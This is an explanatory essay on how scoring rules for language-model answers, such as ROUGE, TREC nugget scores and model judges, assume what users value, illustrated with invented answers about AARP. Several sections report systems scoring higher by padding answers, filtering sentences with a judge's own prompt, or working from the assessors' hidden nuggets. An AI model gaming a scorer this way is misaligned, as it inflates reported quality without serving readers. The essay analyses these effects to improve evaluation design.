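# How scoring rules for model answers encode assumptions about what users value

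## What a scoring rule is and how it assumes a user

A scoring rule, in the evaluation of language models, is a procedure that turns a model's answer into a number. A person can apply it by hand, a program can compute it from a formula, or another language model, a *model judge*, can read the answer and give the verdict. Developers use the numbers to compare models and to train them. (Statisticians use the term more narrowly, as *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) does, for a function that grades a probability forecast against the actual outcome.)

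Any scoring rule determines how much an extra fact, a repetition, an omission and a wrong guess each affect an answer's score. Readers would weigh these differently. Someone checking a date before a meeting wants one line, while someone new to the subject may want a page. The *assumed user* of a scoring rule is the person whom its top-ranked answer would serve best.

### Tasks without a single correct output

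How far a summarization system should shorten a text depends on the reader. Bommasani and Cardie (2020), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets*, examined ten collections of documents paired with summaries. In the CNN and Daily Mail collection, articles average 717 words and their summaries, which are strings of highlight bullets, average 50. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each summary is a single sentence of about 24 words on what the article is about. A scorer can use either kind as a *reference*, a human-written text to compare with the model's output, and a model that imitated one kind perfectly would score badly against the other. Bommasani and Cardie agree with Karen Spärck Jones, who argued in 1999 that a summarizer makes sense only in relation to the context of its use.

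Scoring is more settled for questions with short factual answers, such as the number of calories in a Big Mac. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares systems on shared questions, has set many of these. Even for these, scorers had to decide whether a reply could include anything besides the answer. According to Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, a reply that contained the right answer plus extra words counted as "not exact" and received no credit. A question like "What is AARP?" leaves scorers far more to decide, since dozens of true statements would be relevant and no reader wants them all.

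*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) lists what human raters look for in each kind of text. A summary should cover the key points, avoid repetition, have clear references and stay focused. A dialogue system should make sense, listen, ask enough questions and be enjoyable to talk to. When Sai and colleagues compared existing human ratings across several tasks, most pairs of criteria were only weakly or moderately correlated, so a text that did well on one could easily do badly on another. Anyone who combines the criteria into a single score therefore has to decide which ones matter most.

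### The parts of a scoring rule

That decision has five parts: the unit the rule counts, the test for a match, the weights, the treatment of length, and the averaging.

The unit that a rule scores may be as small as a word, when a formula counts the words an answer shares with a reference. It may be a *nugget*, a single fact small enough that a judge can mark it as present or absent. It may be a criterion in a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one question that the judge marks as met or not met, often with different weights. Or it may be the whole answer, as in a *preference vote*, where a person or a model judge picks the better of two. The choice of unit already leaves out some things that users may value. A rule that counts shared words gives little credit to a good paraphrase, and a rule that counts nuggets does not measure tone.

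A scoring rule also needs a test for whether an answer matches a nugget. In 2004, TREC's human assessors matched nuggets by concept, whatever the wording, and marked each nugget at most once per answer. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o for the same task, labelling each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer. On 36 topics with the same nuggets, human assessors found full support in 35.6% of cases and partial support in 6.6%, while GPT-4o found full support in 27.2% and partial support in 18.7%. If partial matches earn nothing, GPT-4o's labels therefore give lower scores than the human assessors' labels.

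Model judges can also fail to apply the test at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics. The experimenters reversed the meaning of a rubric criterion, left the answer unchanged, and checked whether the judge's verdict reversed too. It reversed for 16.8% of the answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be fair, because an answer that never mentions a drug can fail both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". But this seems unlikely to explain most of them, and if it doesn't, the preferences written into the rubric had little to do with the scores.

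Weights fix how much each unit counts. TREC's assessors divide nuggets into *vital* ones, which a good answer must contain, and *okay* ones, which are worthwhile but dispensable. Pradeep and colleagues compute two scores from the same labels:

- all-nugget score = fully supported nuggets ÷ all nuggets in the key
- vital-only score = fully supported vital nuggets ÷ all vital nuggets in the key

Both scores measure *recall*, also called coverage, which is the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. They differ in which content counts as wanted. The vital-only score was the main one at TREC in 2024, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used it again for systems that search a document collection and write an answer from what they find.

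*Precision*, the counterpart of recall, is the share of an answer's content that is wanted or correct, depending on the rule. It is awkward to compute for facts because, as Voorhees reports, there is no effective way to list every concept in a response. TREC 2004 therefore used length as a stand-in and combined it with recall in an *F-score*, where a number called beta sets how much recall counts. The 2025 track handles length more simply, by capping answers at 400 words. Below the cap, the vital-only score does not factor in length. Upadhyay and colleagues compute precision for citations instead. In their worked example, an answer has three sentences. The first is partly supported by its source, the second is fully supported, and the third has no citation. With half credit for partial support, precision is 1.5 out of two citations, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5 out of three sentences, or 0.5.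 Leaving out a citation thus lowers recall but does not affect precision.

Finally, a system's overall score at TREC is the mean of its scores on each question, which gives every question equal weight. Under the vital-only rule, a vital nugget is therefore worth half a question if the key has two of them and a tenth if it has ten, although readers may not find it five times as useful in the first case. Averaging over people raises a harder problem. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, note that people differ legitimately about a nugget's importance and that "there is no such thing as 'the correct answer'". A key from one assessor applies that person's view to everyone, while a key that combines several assessors' views may match none of them. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) avoids combining views by scoring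 a response for one user, whose preferences it infers from that user's earlier writing.

### Reading the assumed user off the score

Search engine researchers have for some time treated scoring rules as descriptions of users. In *Users Versus Models*, Moffat, Thomas and Scholer match each common measure of a ranked list of documents with a pattern of reading. The share of relevant documents among the first ten describes a user who reads exactly those ten. Reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the first relevant document, describes a user who reads down to that document and stops.

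Some scoring rules don't match how any real user behaves. Average precision is the average of the precision values at the position of each relevant document. If the relevant documents are at positions 2, 5 and 6, the score is (1/2 + 2/5 + 3/6) ÷ 3, or about 0.47. Moffat and colleagues point out that a user who behaved as this formula implies would have to decide whether to read on based on documents they hadn't seen yet.

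Carterette (2011), in *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility*, separates three components in such measures: how the user browses, what each document is worth to the user, and how that worth adds up. With a single short answer browsing matters less, since the reader will probably get to the end. What remains is the worth of each fact and the way the facts add up, and a simple test brings both out. Change an answer in one respect, score it again, and subtract:

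value of the change = score after − score before

Repeating a fact, adding a true side fact, dropping a fact, and reordering facts are especially revealing tests of what a scoring rule assumes about users. Pradeep and colleagues give an example in which the question is how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, and GPT-4o labels one answer against five sample nuggets. The answer fully supports two of the four vital nuggets, partly supports one, and misses one. It also partly supports the only "okay" nugget, that the trade increased slavery within Africa. If these five were the whole key, the answer would score 2/5 = 0.4 on all nuggets and 2/4 = 0.5 on vital nuggets alone.

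| One change to the answer | All-nugget score | Vital-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fact it already states | 0 | 0 |
| State the okay fact in full | +0.20 | 0 |
| Drop a vital fact it states | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Put the sentences in another order | 0 | 0 |

The vital-only score assumes a user who gains nothing from learning that slavery grew within Africa and doesn't mind sentences that are repeated or out of order, which few people would say of themselves.

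The same test works on people and on judges that have no formula to inspect. Sai and colleagues wrote 34 templates, each of which damages a text on one criterion, and asked human raters how much they would change their score. They compared these changes with those of 25 automatic measures and found frequent disagreement. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, applied a similar method to a small model used as a judge, Qwen2.5-7B. KC altered good answers by cutting sentences from the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or repeating sentences, then had the judge choose between the original and the altered version. The judge chose the version padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. Each language had only ten original answers, so this is weak evidence of a difference between languages.

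KC counts each of those choices as an error because it treats repetition as making an answer strictly worse, which is a judgment about users. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) proposes a measure that penalizes redundancy, but acknowledges that repetition can help by making a reader more confident that the information is correct. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it varies an answer's length, treats its quality as constant, and expects the score to stay the same. For a reader on a phone, length may be part of the quality. The one-change test measures how much a rule rewards a change, but judging whether that reward is right requires evidence about users.

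### Four answers to "What is AARP?"

TREC's 2004 test asked systems a series of questions about each of 65 subjects, such as AARP, a large American membership organization for older people. Each series ended with an item called "Other", which systems were to treat as a request for further interesting information that the user did not know enough to ask about. Voorhees explicitly describes the user the organizers assumed, an adult native English speaker who is an "average" reader of American newspapers and wants to know more about a term that came up in one of them.

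NIST's assessors stood in for this user. For each subject an assessor drew up a list of nuggets, using earlier research and the answers that the competing systems had sent in, and marked some as vital. Anything that earlier questions in the series had covered stayed off the list, so the key is less complete than one written for the plain question "What is AARP?" would be. Lin and Demner-Fushman reproduce it, and in slightly fuller wording it reads:

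| Class | Nugget |
|---|---|
| Vital | It has more than 30 million members |
| Vital | It is the largest organization for seniors |
| Vital | It is the largest dues-paying organization |
| Vital | People can join from the age of 50 |
| Okay | It spends heavily on research and education |
| Okay | It shortened its name to attract baby boomers |
| Okay | Volunteers do most of its work |
| Okay | It receives millions for product endorsements |
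| Okay | It receives millions from product endorsements |

The last two entries state the same fact. The 2004 rules let one passage match several nuggets, so a single sentence about endorsements could earn credit twice. This key gives endorsement income twice the weight of volunteering, probably unintentionally.

Now take four invented answers. Every statement in them is true, and their lengths are in characters without spaces, as TREC counted them.

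| Answer | Content | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | The four vital facts | 300 |
| B | All nine facts in the key | 1,200 |
| C | Three of the four vital facts | 200 |
| D | A's four facts, each stated twice | 600 |

D is A with repetition added, and C is A with a fact removed. B adds the okay facts but is also wordier, at about 133 characters per listed fact compared with 75 for A, so comparing A and B doesn't separate how a rule weighs extra facts from how it weighs extra words. Someone reading on a phone might choose C. A student writing an essay would probably want B, and someone hearing the answer read aloud once might appreciate D.

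### Whether designers mean to describe anyone

A designer may object that they had no such reader in mind. People often choose a scoring rule because it is cheap or because it reliably separates good systems from bad ones. Pradeep and colleagues found that NIST's assessors took about 2.5 hours per topic to write nuggets by hand and roughly an hour to correct a machine's draft, and they give cost as one reason for automating the work. Lin and Demner-Fushman fault the 2004 rule partly because it gave so many systems a zero that it could not tell them apart. Moffat and colleagues list several ways to choose a measure, including rhetoric, stability and sensitivity, but only one, how well the measure matches real behavior, concerns users. Carterette observes that discounted cumulative gain, a popular measure of search results, remained in wider use than a rival that fitted click records better.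 He considers inertia and familiarity as explanations, but leans towards the view that the popular measure captures something more useful to developers.

The objection is right about designers' motives, but the ranking defines the assumed user, whatever the designer intended. Clarke and colleagues argue that evaluation measures have to reflect what users need because they act as objective functions, the quantities that developers tune a system to increase. Their example is duplication. In one large collection of US government web pages, more than 17% of the documents were essentially copies of others. A search engine that returned several copies of one relevant page could score highly on the standard measures but would annoy its users. A system tuned on those measures could return copies even if the designers of the measures had no opinion about them.

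Developers can also optimize for nugget scores. *NuggetIndex* (2026) presents it as an advantage that they can target nuggets directly in retrieval and optimize it for nugget recall. If recall counts only vital nuggets, a team optimizing for it has no reason to keep a sentence about AARP's volunteers. Reinforcement learning goes further by making the score a *reward*, the number a model is trained to increase, so what the rule credits and penalizes shapes every answer the model gives afterwards.

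How much this matters depends on what people do with the score. A lab that uses a crude rule only to catch systems that return nonsense imposes hardly any preferences on users, since almost all of them would agree with the verdict. But if the lab uses the rule to choose between two competent systems, one that writes like A and one that writes like B, the rule determines which one users get.

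## Coverage and length: how much an answer should say

A scoring rule that rewards coverage also needs to limit length, because otherwise an answer could avoid missing any wanted fact by including everything. Designers have fixed the length in advance, compared it with the length of a reference, or deducted points for excess, and each method assumes something different about what users want.

### Word overlap with a reference

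ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference. Chin-Yew Lin proposed it in *ROUGE* (2004) as a less laborious substitute for human judges. Even simple grading by hand would have taken over 3,000 hours at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), NIST's large test of summarization systems.

The basic version, ROUGE-N, divides both texts into *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words, and computes recall:

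ROUGE-N = n-grams the summary shares with the reference ÷ all n-grams in the reference

Suppose the reference is "AARP is the largest organization for seniors" and a system writes "AARP is the largest seniors group". With n = 1, the system's summary contains five of the reference's seven words, so ROUGE-1 is 5/7, or 0.71. With n = 2, it contains three of the reference's six pairs of neighboring words ("AARP is", "is the", "the largest"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.5. The word "group" adds nothing to either score, although here it means the same as "organization".

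Matching longer n-grams makes a score only slightly sensitive to word order. In one of Chin-Yew Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, "the gunman", so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. A variant called ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The first sentence scores 3/4 and the second 2/4.

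The recall formula does not include the length of the summary, so a system that copied out the whole article would match most of any reference. DUC prevented this by setting lengths: about 100 words for most summaries of a single article, about 10 for headline-like ones, and between 10 and 400 for summaries of several articles. ROUGE-L can combine recall with precision in an F-score, but DUC set the beta parameter so high that only recall counted.

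Scoring by recall alone does no harm when every system writes the same number of words. If a summary of c words shares m words with a reference of r words, its recall is m/r and its precision is m/c. With c fixed, both measures put the systems in the same order. The assumption about how much users want to read is then in the instructions to the systems instead of in the formula.

Researchers later wanted to compare systems that wrote at different lengths, and for this they adopted the F-score with beta set to 1, known as F1. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) describes it as the "more balanced" measure:

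ROUGE F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For single words, F1 simplifies to 2m ÷ (c + r), where m is the number of matching words, c is the length of the summary and r is the length of the reference. A summary half as long as the reference can match at most half of its words, so its F1 cannot exceed 0.67. A summary twice as long has the same limit, even if it matches every word in the reference. To score 1, a summary must have as many words as the reference. In this sense, using F1 assumes that the reference's length is the right one, whether the reference is a single sentence from XSum or a set of highlights from the Daily Mail.

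If the system adds "and people can join at age 50" to the end of the AARP summary, recall stays at 0.71, but F1 falls from 0.77 to 0.50 because none of the seven new words is in the reference. TREC's assessor considered the joining age vital, but F1 penalizes the system for including it because this reference's writer left it out.

Real summaries match their references only in part, so the length that maximizes F1 can differ greatly from the reference's length. Under the F1 formula, extra words raise the score whenever the share of them that match is more than half the current score. For a summary that scores 0.40, padding helps if one added word in four matches. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) measured this effect with a simple program that makes a headline by copying the first few words of its source. F1 was highest at about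 18 words. Copying eight words, the usual baseline in that field, scored 4.2 points lower on a 100-point scale. A developer could therefore report progress just by making headlines longer.

Summaries of whole articles show a similar pattern. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compared systems that all produced longer summaries than the CNN and Daily Mail references, which averaged 55 words. GSum's summaries were around 40% longer than GLOBAL's, yet the two systems had very similar ROUGE-1 F1 scores. Someone reading many of these summaries would notice the difference in length and might well prefer the shorter ones.

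*Revisiting the Gold Standard* recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality, while *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* recommends comparing only systems whose outputs are about equally long. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) went back to a fixed length. Its experimenters kept only articles whose reference summaries had 95 to 105 words, which left 286 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection, and told the models to write 100 words. This makes the comparison fairer, but it assumes that users want summaries twice as long as the collection's typical summary.

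### TREC's nugget score

NIST met the same problem in a pilot test with 25 questions, such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?", that let systems return any amount of text. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) explains that recall alone could not be used for scoring because a system that returned the entire document collection would get a perfect score on every question. Assessors also could not reliably count the facts in phrases like "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", from a response about the actor Christopher Reeve.

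The use of length as a stand-in for precision dates from this pilot, and rests on the assumption that users would prefer the shorter of two definitions with the same content. Lin and Demner-Fushman set out the official calculation, which uses four counts:

- r = vital nuggets in the answer
- a = okay nuggets in the answer
- R = vital nuggets in the key
- l = length of the answer in characters, without spaces

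The score follows in four steps:

1. recall = r ÷ R
2. allowance = 100 × (r + a)
3. precision = 1 if l is below the allowance, and otherwise 1 − (l − allowance) ÷ l
4. F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

When an answer exceeds its allowance, the third step simplifies to allowance ÷ l, so an answer twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5. A hundred characters is roughly 20 English words, enough to state one fact in a sentence.

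Under the allowance, a short response can include uninformative fragments without losing precision. The response about Reeve contained two of the three vital facts and one okay fact, which gave it an allowance of 300 characters. It also contained the uninformative phrase "the name attraction", but the whole response was under 200 characters, so its precision was still 1.

Okay nuggets add nothing to recall, but each one raises the allowance by 100 characters. Voorhees meant this to keep them from affecting the score, but if an answer has already exceeded its allowance, adding an okay fact in fewer than 100 characters raises its precision and therefore its score. An answer made up entirely of okay facts scores zero, because its recall is zero. For a 2005 question about the F-16 fighter jet, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974, so a system that left out this date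 got no credit for anything else it found.

NIST set beta to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in 2004 and 2005. Dang and Lin (2007) report in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* that 3 became the usual value and that systems still had no explicit limit on length. Only the penalty in the formula kept answers short.

### What beta means

Voorhees describes a beta of 5 as making recall five times as important as precision, and the overview of the 2004 track describes 3 in the same way. The formula gives a different exchange rate. Differentiating F with respect to recall and to precision, and dividing one result by the other, gives:

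value of a point of recall ÷ value of a point of precision = β² × (precision ÷ recall)²

When precision and recall are equal, a point of recall is therefore worth β² points of precision, or 9 points at beta 3 and 25 at beta 5. At beta 3, the phrase "three times as important" fits the case where recall is three times as high as precision. The right-hand side is then 9 × (1/3)² = 1, so a small gain in either is worth the same. Chin-Yew Lin also defines beta by this condition, although the paper prints the ratio upside down, as precision over recall.

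The rate also depends on the answer. For a short answer with a precision of 1 that contains half of the vital facts, a point of recall at beta 3 is worth 36 points of precision, so adding the missing facts raises the score even if it also adds a good deal of padding.

Here are the scores for the three AARP answers without repetition. A gives the four vital facts in 300 characters, B gives all nine facts in 1,200, and C gives three of the vital facts in 200.

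| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Allowance | 400 | 900 | 300 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| F at beta 5 | 1 | 0.987 | 0.757 |
| F at beta 3 | 1 | 0.968 | 0.769 |
| F at beta 1 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| F at beta 0.5 | 1 | 0.789 | 0.938 |

B loses a quarter of its precision and C a quarter of its recall. At beta 1 these losses count equally, so the answers tie. B scores well above C at beta 3 and well below it at beta 0.5. The choice of beta alone therefore decides whether the assumed user prefers the long, complete answer or the short, incomplete one.

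Beta also determines how long B could become, with the same nine facts, before its score fell to C's. Setting the two scores equal gives a length of 900 × (1 + β²/3) characters. That is 975 characters at beta 0.5, 1,200 (B's actual length) at beta 1, 3,600 at beta 3 and 8,400 at beta 5. A beta of 5 therefore assumes a user who would read an answer up to 42 times as long as C to avoid missing one vital fact in four. It is hard to believe that the average newspaper reader NIST had in mind would do so.

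Voorhees notes that changing beta allows for different user preferences, but it can't allow for all of them. A scores 1 at every value of beta, so C never beats it, even though someone reading on a phone might prefer C. This happens because both answers are shorter than their allowances, and being shorter still earns no credit. If the allowance were 50 characters per nugget instead of 100, A's precision would fall to 0.67 and C's to 0.75, and C would win at beta 0.5 by 0.75 to 0.71. The 100-character allowance is therefore as much an assumption about users as beta is, though it gets less attention.

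### How well a high beta fits readers

Voorhees calls the beta value of 5 "arbitrary", but the pilot provided some evidence for it. Before anyone listed nuggets, two assessors per question gave each response overall marks for content and organization. They rated system F highest and A second, with responses averaging 936 and 1,121 characters, and rated C and H lowest, with averages of 85 and 34. The F-score at beta 5 put the same two systems at the top and the same two at the bottom. When Voorhees lowered beta, system G, which averaged 165 characters, moved into first place, and B, which had the longest responses at an average of 1,237, dropped to last.

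The assessors' impressions therefore fit a high beta better than a low one. But they were supposed to penalize irrelevant material under organization, and their overall mark gave content much more weight, so the marks that the formula had to match already partly favored coverage. An assessor also has to read a whole response to judge it, while an ordinary reader can stop reading.

The full-scale test in 2003 exposed the weakness of beta 5. BBN Technologies, a research company, had built an elaborate system that answered definition questions by extracting facts from documents, ranking them and removing duplicates. In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel report that they also submitted a crude baseline. It collected sentences that mentioned the subject, skipped any that mostly repeated earlier words, and stopped once the answer passed 4,000 characters. They set the limit that high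 because they knew the score favored recall. The baseline scored 0.49 and beat every run that NIST received except BBN's own three, the best of which scored 0.555.

Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Systems for this kind of question may still have been immature, or the long answers may have "fooled" a score that weighted recall too heavily. The arithmetic at least partly supports the second explanation. If a key has five vital facts, one answer might give four of them and an okay fact in 4,000 characters, while another gives three in 300.

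| | 4,000 characters | 300 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.125 | 1 |
| F at beta 5 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| F at beta 3 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Under the scoring rule, one more vital fact is worth 3,700 more characters of reading when beta is 5, but not when beta is 3, the value NIST used from the following year.

The weighting also gave developers more reason to improve recall than precision. When Xu and colleagues recalculated their best run's score as if its precision had been perfect on every question, the average rose only from 0.555 to 0.614. With perfect recall instead, it would have been 0.797. A team trying to raise its score would have worked on finding more facts rather than cutting padding, even if readers minded padding more than missing facts.

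### Coverage under a word limit

TREC's vital-only score, which the organizers of the 2025 track call *strict vital recall*, has no beta and no length allowance, so B's extra 900 characters don't lower its score. A and B both score 1, and C scores 0.75. The F-score approaches these same values as beta grows without limit.

The 2025 track caps answers at 400 words, which limits how much systems can gain by writing more, much as DUC's limits did for ROUGE. But a system that has covered the main points in 150 words gains nothing by stopping there, and another 250 words might contain a vital nugget. The score therefore encourages systems to use all 400 words, even for questions that need far fewer. This may be reasonable for the track's own questions, which are several sentences long. One about the effects of sport on society mentions athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment, training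 and mindset. Someone who writes such a request presumably expects to read for a few minutes.

Few answers came close to full coverage. Strict vital recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.39 among the runs that Upadhyay and colleagues list, on the 22 requests for which human assessors both edited the nuggets and matched them to the answers. The 400-word limit may be part of the reason, since a broad request can have more vital facts than fit.

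The organizers also computed a second kind of coverage. They split each request into simpler parts, such as athlete compensation and inclusion in sports, and counted a part as covered once the answer fully supported at least one nugget that belonged to it. Strict vital recall gives a second vital fact about athletes' pay as much credit as the first, but part coverage gives it none, so a system gains more by moving on to the next part. The two scores can therefore rank systems differently. One run from the group "tus" contained 33% of the vital nuggets and covered 55% of the parts, while one from the group WaterlooClarke contained 29% and covered 62%. The tus run would suit someone who wants depth on a few points, and the WaterlooClarke run would suit someone who wants at least something on each.

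### Precision without coverage

Some rules leave out recall instead. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into short factual statements and reports the share of them that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. Omissions don't count against the text. A, B and C all score 1 because everything in them is true. The single sentence "AARP has more than 30 million members" also scores 1.

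A system that is unsure of its facts then does better by saying less. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right about the membership figure and an 80% chance for each of the other eight facts in the key. Its expected score is 0.95 if it gives only the figure and about 0.82 if it gives all nine facts. This scoring assumes a user who can't stand errors and doesn't mind learning almost nothing. FActScore is more useful as a check on accuracy when something else, such as a required length, determines how much the system has to say.

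Dividing by length has a similar effect even when every fact is correct. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports *nugget density*, the number of nuggets covered divided by the number of sentences. If every sentence had 100 characters, C would score 3/2 = 1.5, A would score 4/3 = 1.33, and B would score 9/12 = 0.75. C comes first despite missing a vital fact, because adding that fact would take a whole sentence and lower an average that is already above one fact per sentence.

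Dietz and colleagues also tested how removing sentences to score better on such measures affects their own system, Crucible. Crucible drafts questions about a topic, searches for passages that answer them, and assembles a report with citations. A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then compares the report with nuggets that human assessors wrote. When Crucible used the judge's own prompt to match sentences to its questions and removed every sentence without a match, nugget density rose by 11% to 140%, depending on the version. Nugget recall tended to fall, as expected when text is only removed, though it sometimes rose for short reports.

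### Knowing which facts are on the list

Recall gives credit only for facts in the key, however a rule handles length. The main experiment in *Insider Knowledge* tested how much a system could gain from knowing those facts. It used 19 requests for reports on a collection of Chinese, Russian and Persian documents. Assessors had written the key without help from a language model, with between 10 and 20 nuggets for a typical request. Dietz and colleagues replaced Crucible's own questions with the assessors' nuggets, as though the system had guessed the key exactly, and nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When Crucible also filtered its sentences with the judge's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on recall, density, the share of relevant sentences and citation support.

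This is an extreme case, since no system would normally guess every nugget. But Dietz and colleagues warn that partial guesses will become common as evaluators let language models propose the nuggets, because a system built on a similar model may propose the same ones. In one example, Crucible, working only from its own questions, arrived at an assessor's nugget about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

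To see whether the higher scores meant better reports, the team read two reports on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup. Crucible had written one normally and the other with both the assessors' nuggets and the judge's prompts. The team could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. They liked the normal report's wide range of figures on pending cases, lost cases and the size of settlements. The other report was clearer about who was involved in each case, and one member found its citations more faithful.

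Two reports on one topic, read by the people who built the system, aren't enough to establish how often this happens, but the disagreement fits how recall works. A figure that readers would like to know earns no credit if the assessor didn't list it, and under a length limit, including it leaves less room for material that would.

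## Repetition and novelty: what a fact is worth when the reader already has it

A fact on the assessor's list may be useless to a reader who already has it, either because the answer stated it a few lines earlier or because the reader knew it before asking. A judge can detect repetition by reading the answer, but a scoring rule can account for what the reader already knew only if someone specifies it.

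### Facts the answer has already stated

Answer D states AARP's four vital facts twice, in 600 characters. Its recall is 1, the same as A's, so the two get the same TREC vital-only score. The newer scheme in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) lets assessors add "avoid" nuggets for wrong, off-topic or otherwise undesirable information, but D and A still tie on its coverage score, which counts how many wanted nuggets an answer addresses.

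The TREC F-score does rank D below A. Each nugget counts only once, so D has the same 400-character allowance as A, and its precision is 400/600, or 0.67. At beta 3:

F = 10 × 0.667 × 1 ÷ (9 × 0.667 + 1) = 0.952

D loses these points only because of its length. If its second half described AARP's magazine, which isn't in the key, the score would still be 0.952. If D fit its eight statements into 400 characters, it would score 1. *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) lists the principles behind this kind of scoring, none of which concerns repetition as such. The formula therefore assumes a user who minds the extra reading but doesn't care whether it is repetition or something new that the assessor left out.

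The AARP key lists endorsement income twice, which also affects how D compares with B. One sentence about endorsements gives B an allowance of 200 characters instead of 100. If the two entries were merged, B's total allowance would fall from 900 to 800 characters and its precision from 0.75 to 0.67, the same as D's. B and D would then have the same F-score at every beta, even though B states eight different facts in 1,200 characters and D states four facts twice in 600. B's lead at beta 3, 0.968 to 0.952, therefore comes entirely from the duplicate entry.

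*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which automatically generates nuggets as question-answer pairs, guards against duplicates by grouping paraphrased questions and keeping one from each group. Rubrics need a similar check, because an answer can earn credit twice for the same merit if two criteria overlap.

### A discount for each repeat

Search engine researchers have dealt with repetition more directly. Clarke and colleagues propose a measure called α-nDCG, a version of normalized discounted cumulative gain that lowers the credit for a nugget each time it reappears in a ranked list of documents. The gain from a document is a sum over the nuggets it contains:

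gain = sum of (1 − α)^(number of higher-ranked documents containing the same nugget)

At an alpha of 0.5, a nugget earns 1 on its first appearance, 0.5 on its second and 0.25 on its third. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)", using questions that TREC had asked about the company as nuggets. The first eight results give:

| Rank | Questions the document answers | Gain |
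|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who tried to take over NCL, and one other | 2 |
| 2 | Who tried to take over NCL | 0.5 |
| 3 | Who tried to take over NCL | 0.25 |
| 4 | None | 0 |
| 5 | Names of NCL's ships, and one other | 2 |
| 6 | Names of NCL's ships | 0.5 |
| 7 | Name of NCL's private island | 1 |
| 8 | Names of NCL's ships | 0.25 |

The first three results have a total gain of 2.75. The documents at ranks 1, 5 and 7 would have a total of 5, because they don't repeat one another. The measure then divides each gain by log₂(1 + rank), since users have to work harder to reach lower results, and divides the sum of these discounted gains by the sum for the best possible order. This gives the first three results a score of 0.65. With alpha set to 0, so that repeats earn full credit, they would score 0.83.

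Clarke and colleagues derive the discount from the possibility that assessors make mistakes. They assume that an assessor who marks a document as containing a fact is right with probability α, and that a reader who has already received the fact gains nothing from seeing it again. After one marked document, the reader still lacks the fact with probability 1 − α. After two, the probability is (1 − α)². A repeat therefore earns credit only because the earlier documents might not have contained the fact.

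Alpha is derived as the probability that an assessor's positive judgment is right, but in practice it also sets how much users dislike repetition, and these two meanings can conflict. Clarke and colleagues suggest an alpha of 0.36 for their data because they found many of the answers with automatic text patterns that were right only 36% of the time when checked against official judgments. A second mention would then score 0.64. If assessors who were right 95% of the time replaced the patterns, a second mention would score 0.05, even though users would be no less patient with repetition. Setting alpha to 0 gives repeats full credit, but in the derivation it would mean that the assessor's positive judgments are never right.

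The discount also never gives a repeat a negative value. In a list of ten results, a repeat still does harm because it takes a place that a document with new facts could have filled. In an answer of unlimited length, a repeat displaces nothing. If a scorer treated D's eight statements as separate items and ignored their order, D would gain 4 + (4 × 0.5) = 6 at alpha 0.5, compared with 4 for A. Clarke and colleagues count a nugget only once within any one document, which would make D's score equal to A's again. Anyone who applies the discount within a single answer therefore needs a separate penalty for length, and in training would also have to decide how to split the credit among the repeated sentences.

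The choice of alpha can affect which search methods developers adopt. In pseudo-relevance feedback, a search engine assumes that the top results of a first search are relevant, adds words typical of them to the query, and searches again. Clarke and colleagues tested two versions of this method on 75 subjects from TREC 2006, which averaged 17 nuggets each. At alpha 0, both versions beat an ordinary search, significantly so at most of the depths they checked. At alpha 0.5 the improvement disappeared, so a developer who measured there would have no reason to adopt the technique. At higher values, the feedback runs scored below the ordinary search, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's introduction describes the effect as the opposite of the usual gain, which overstates these results.

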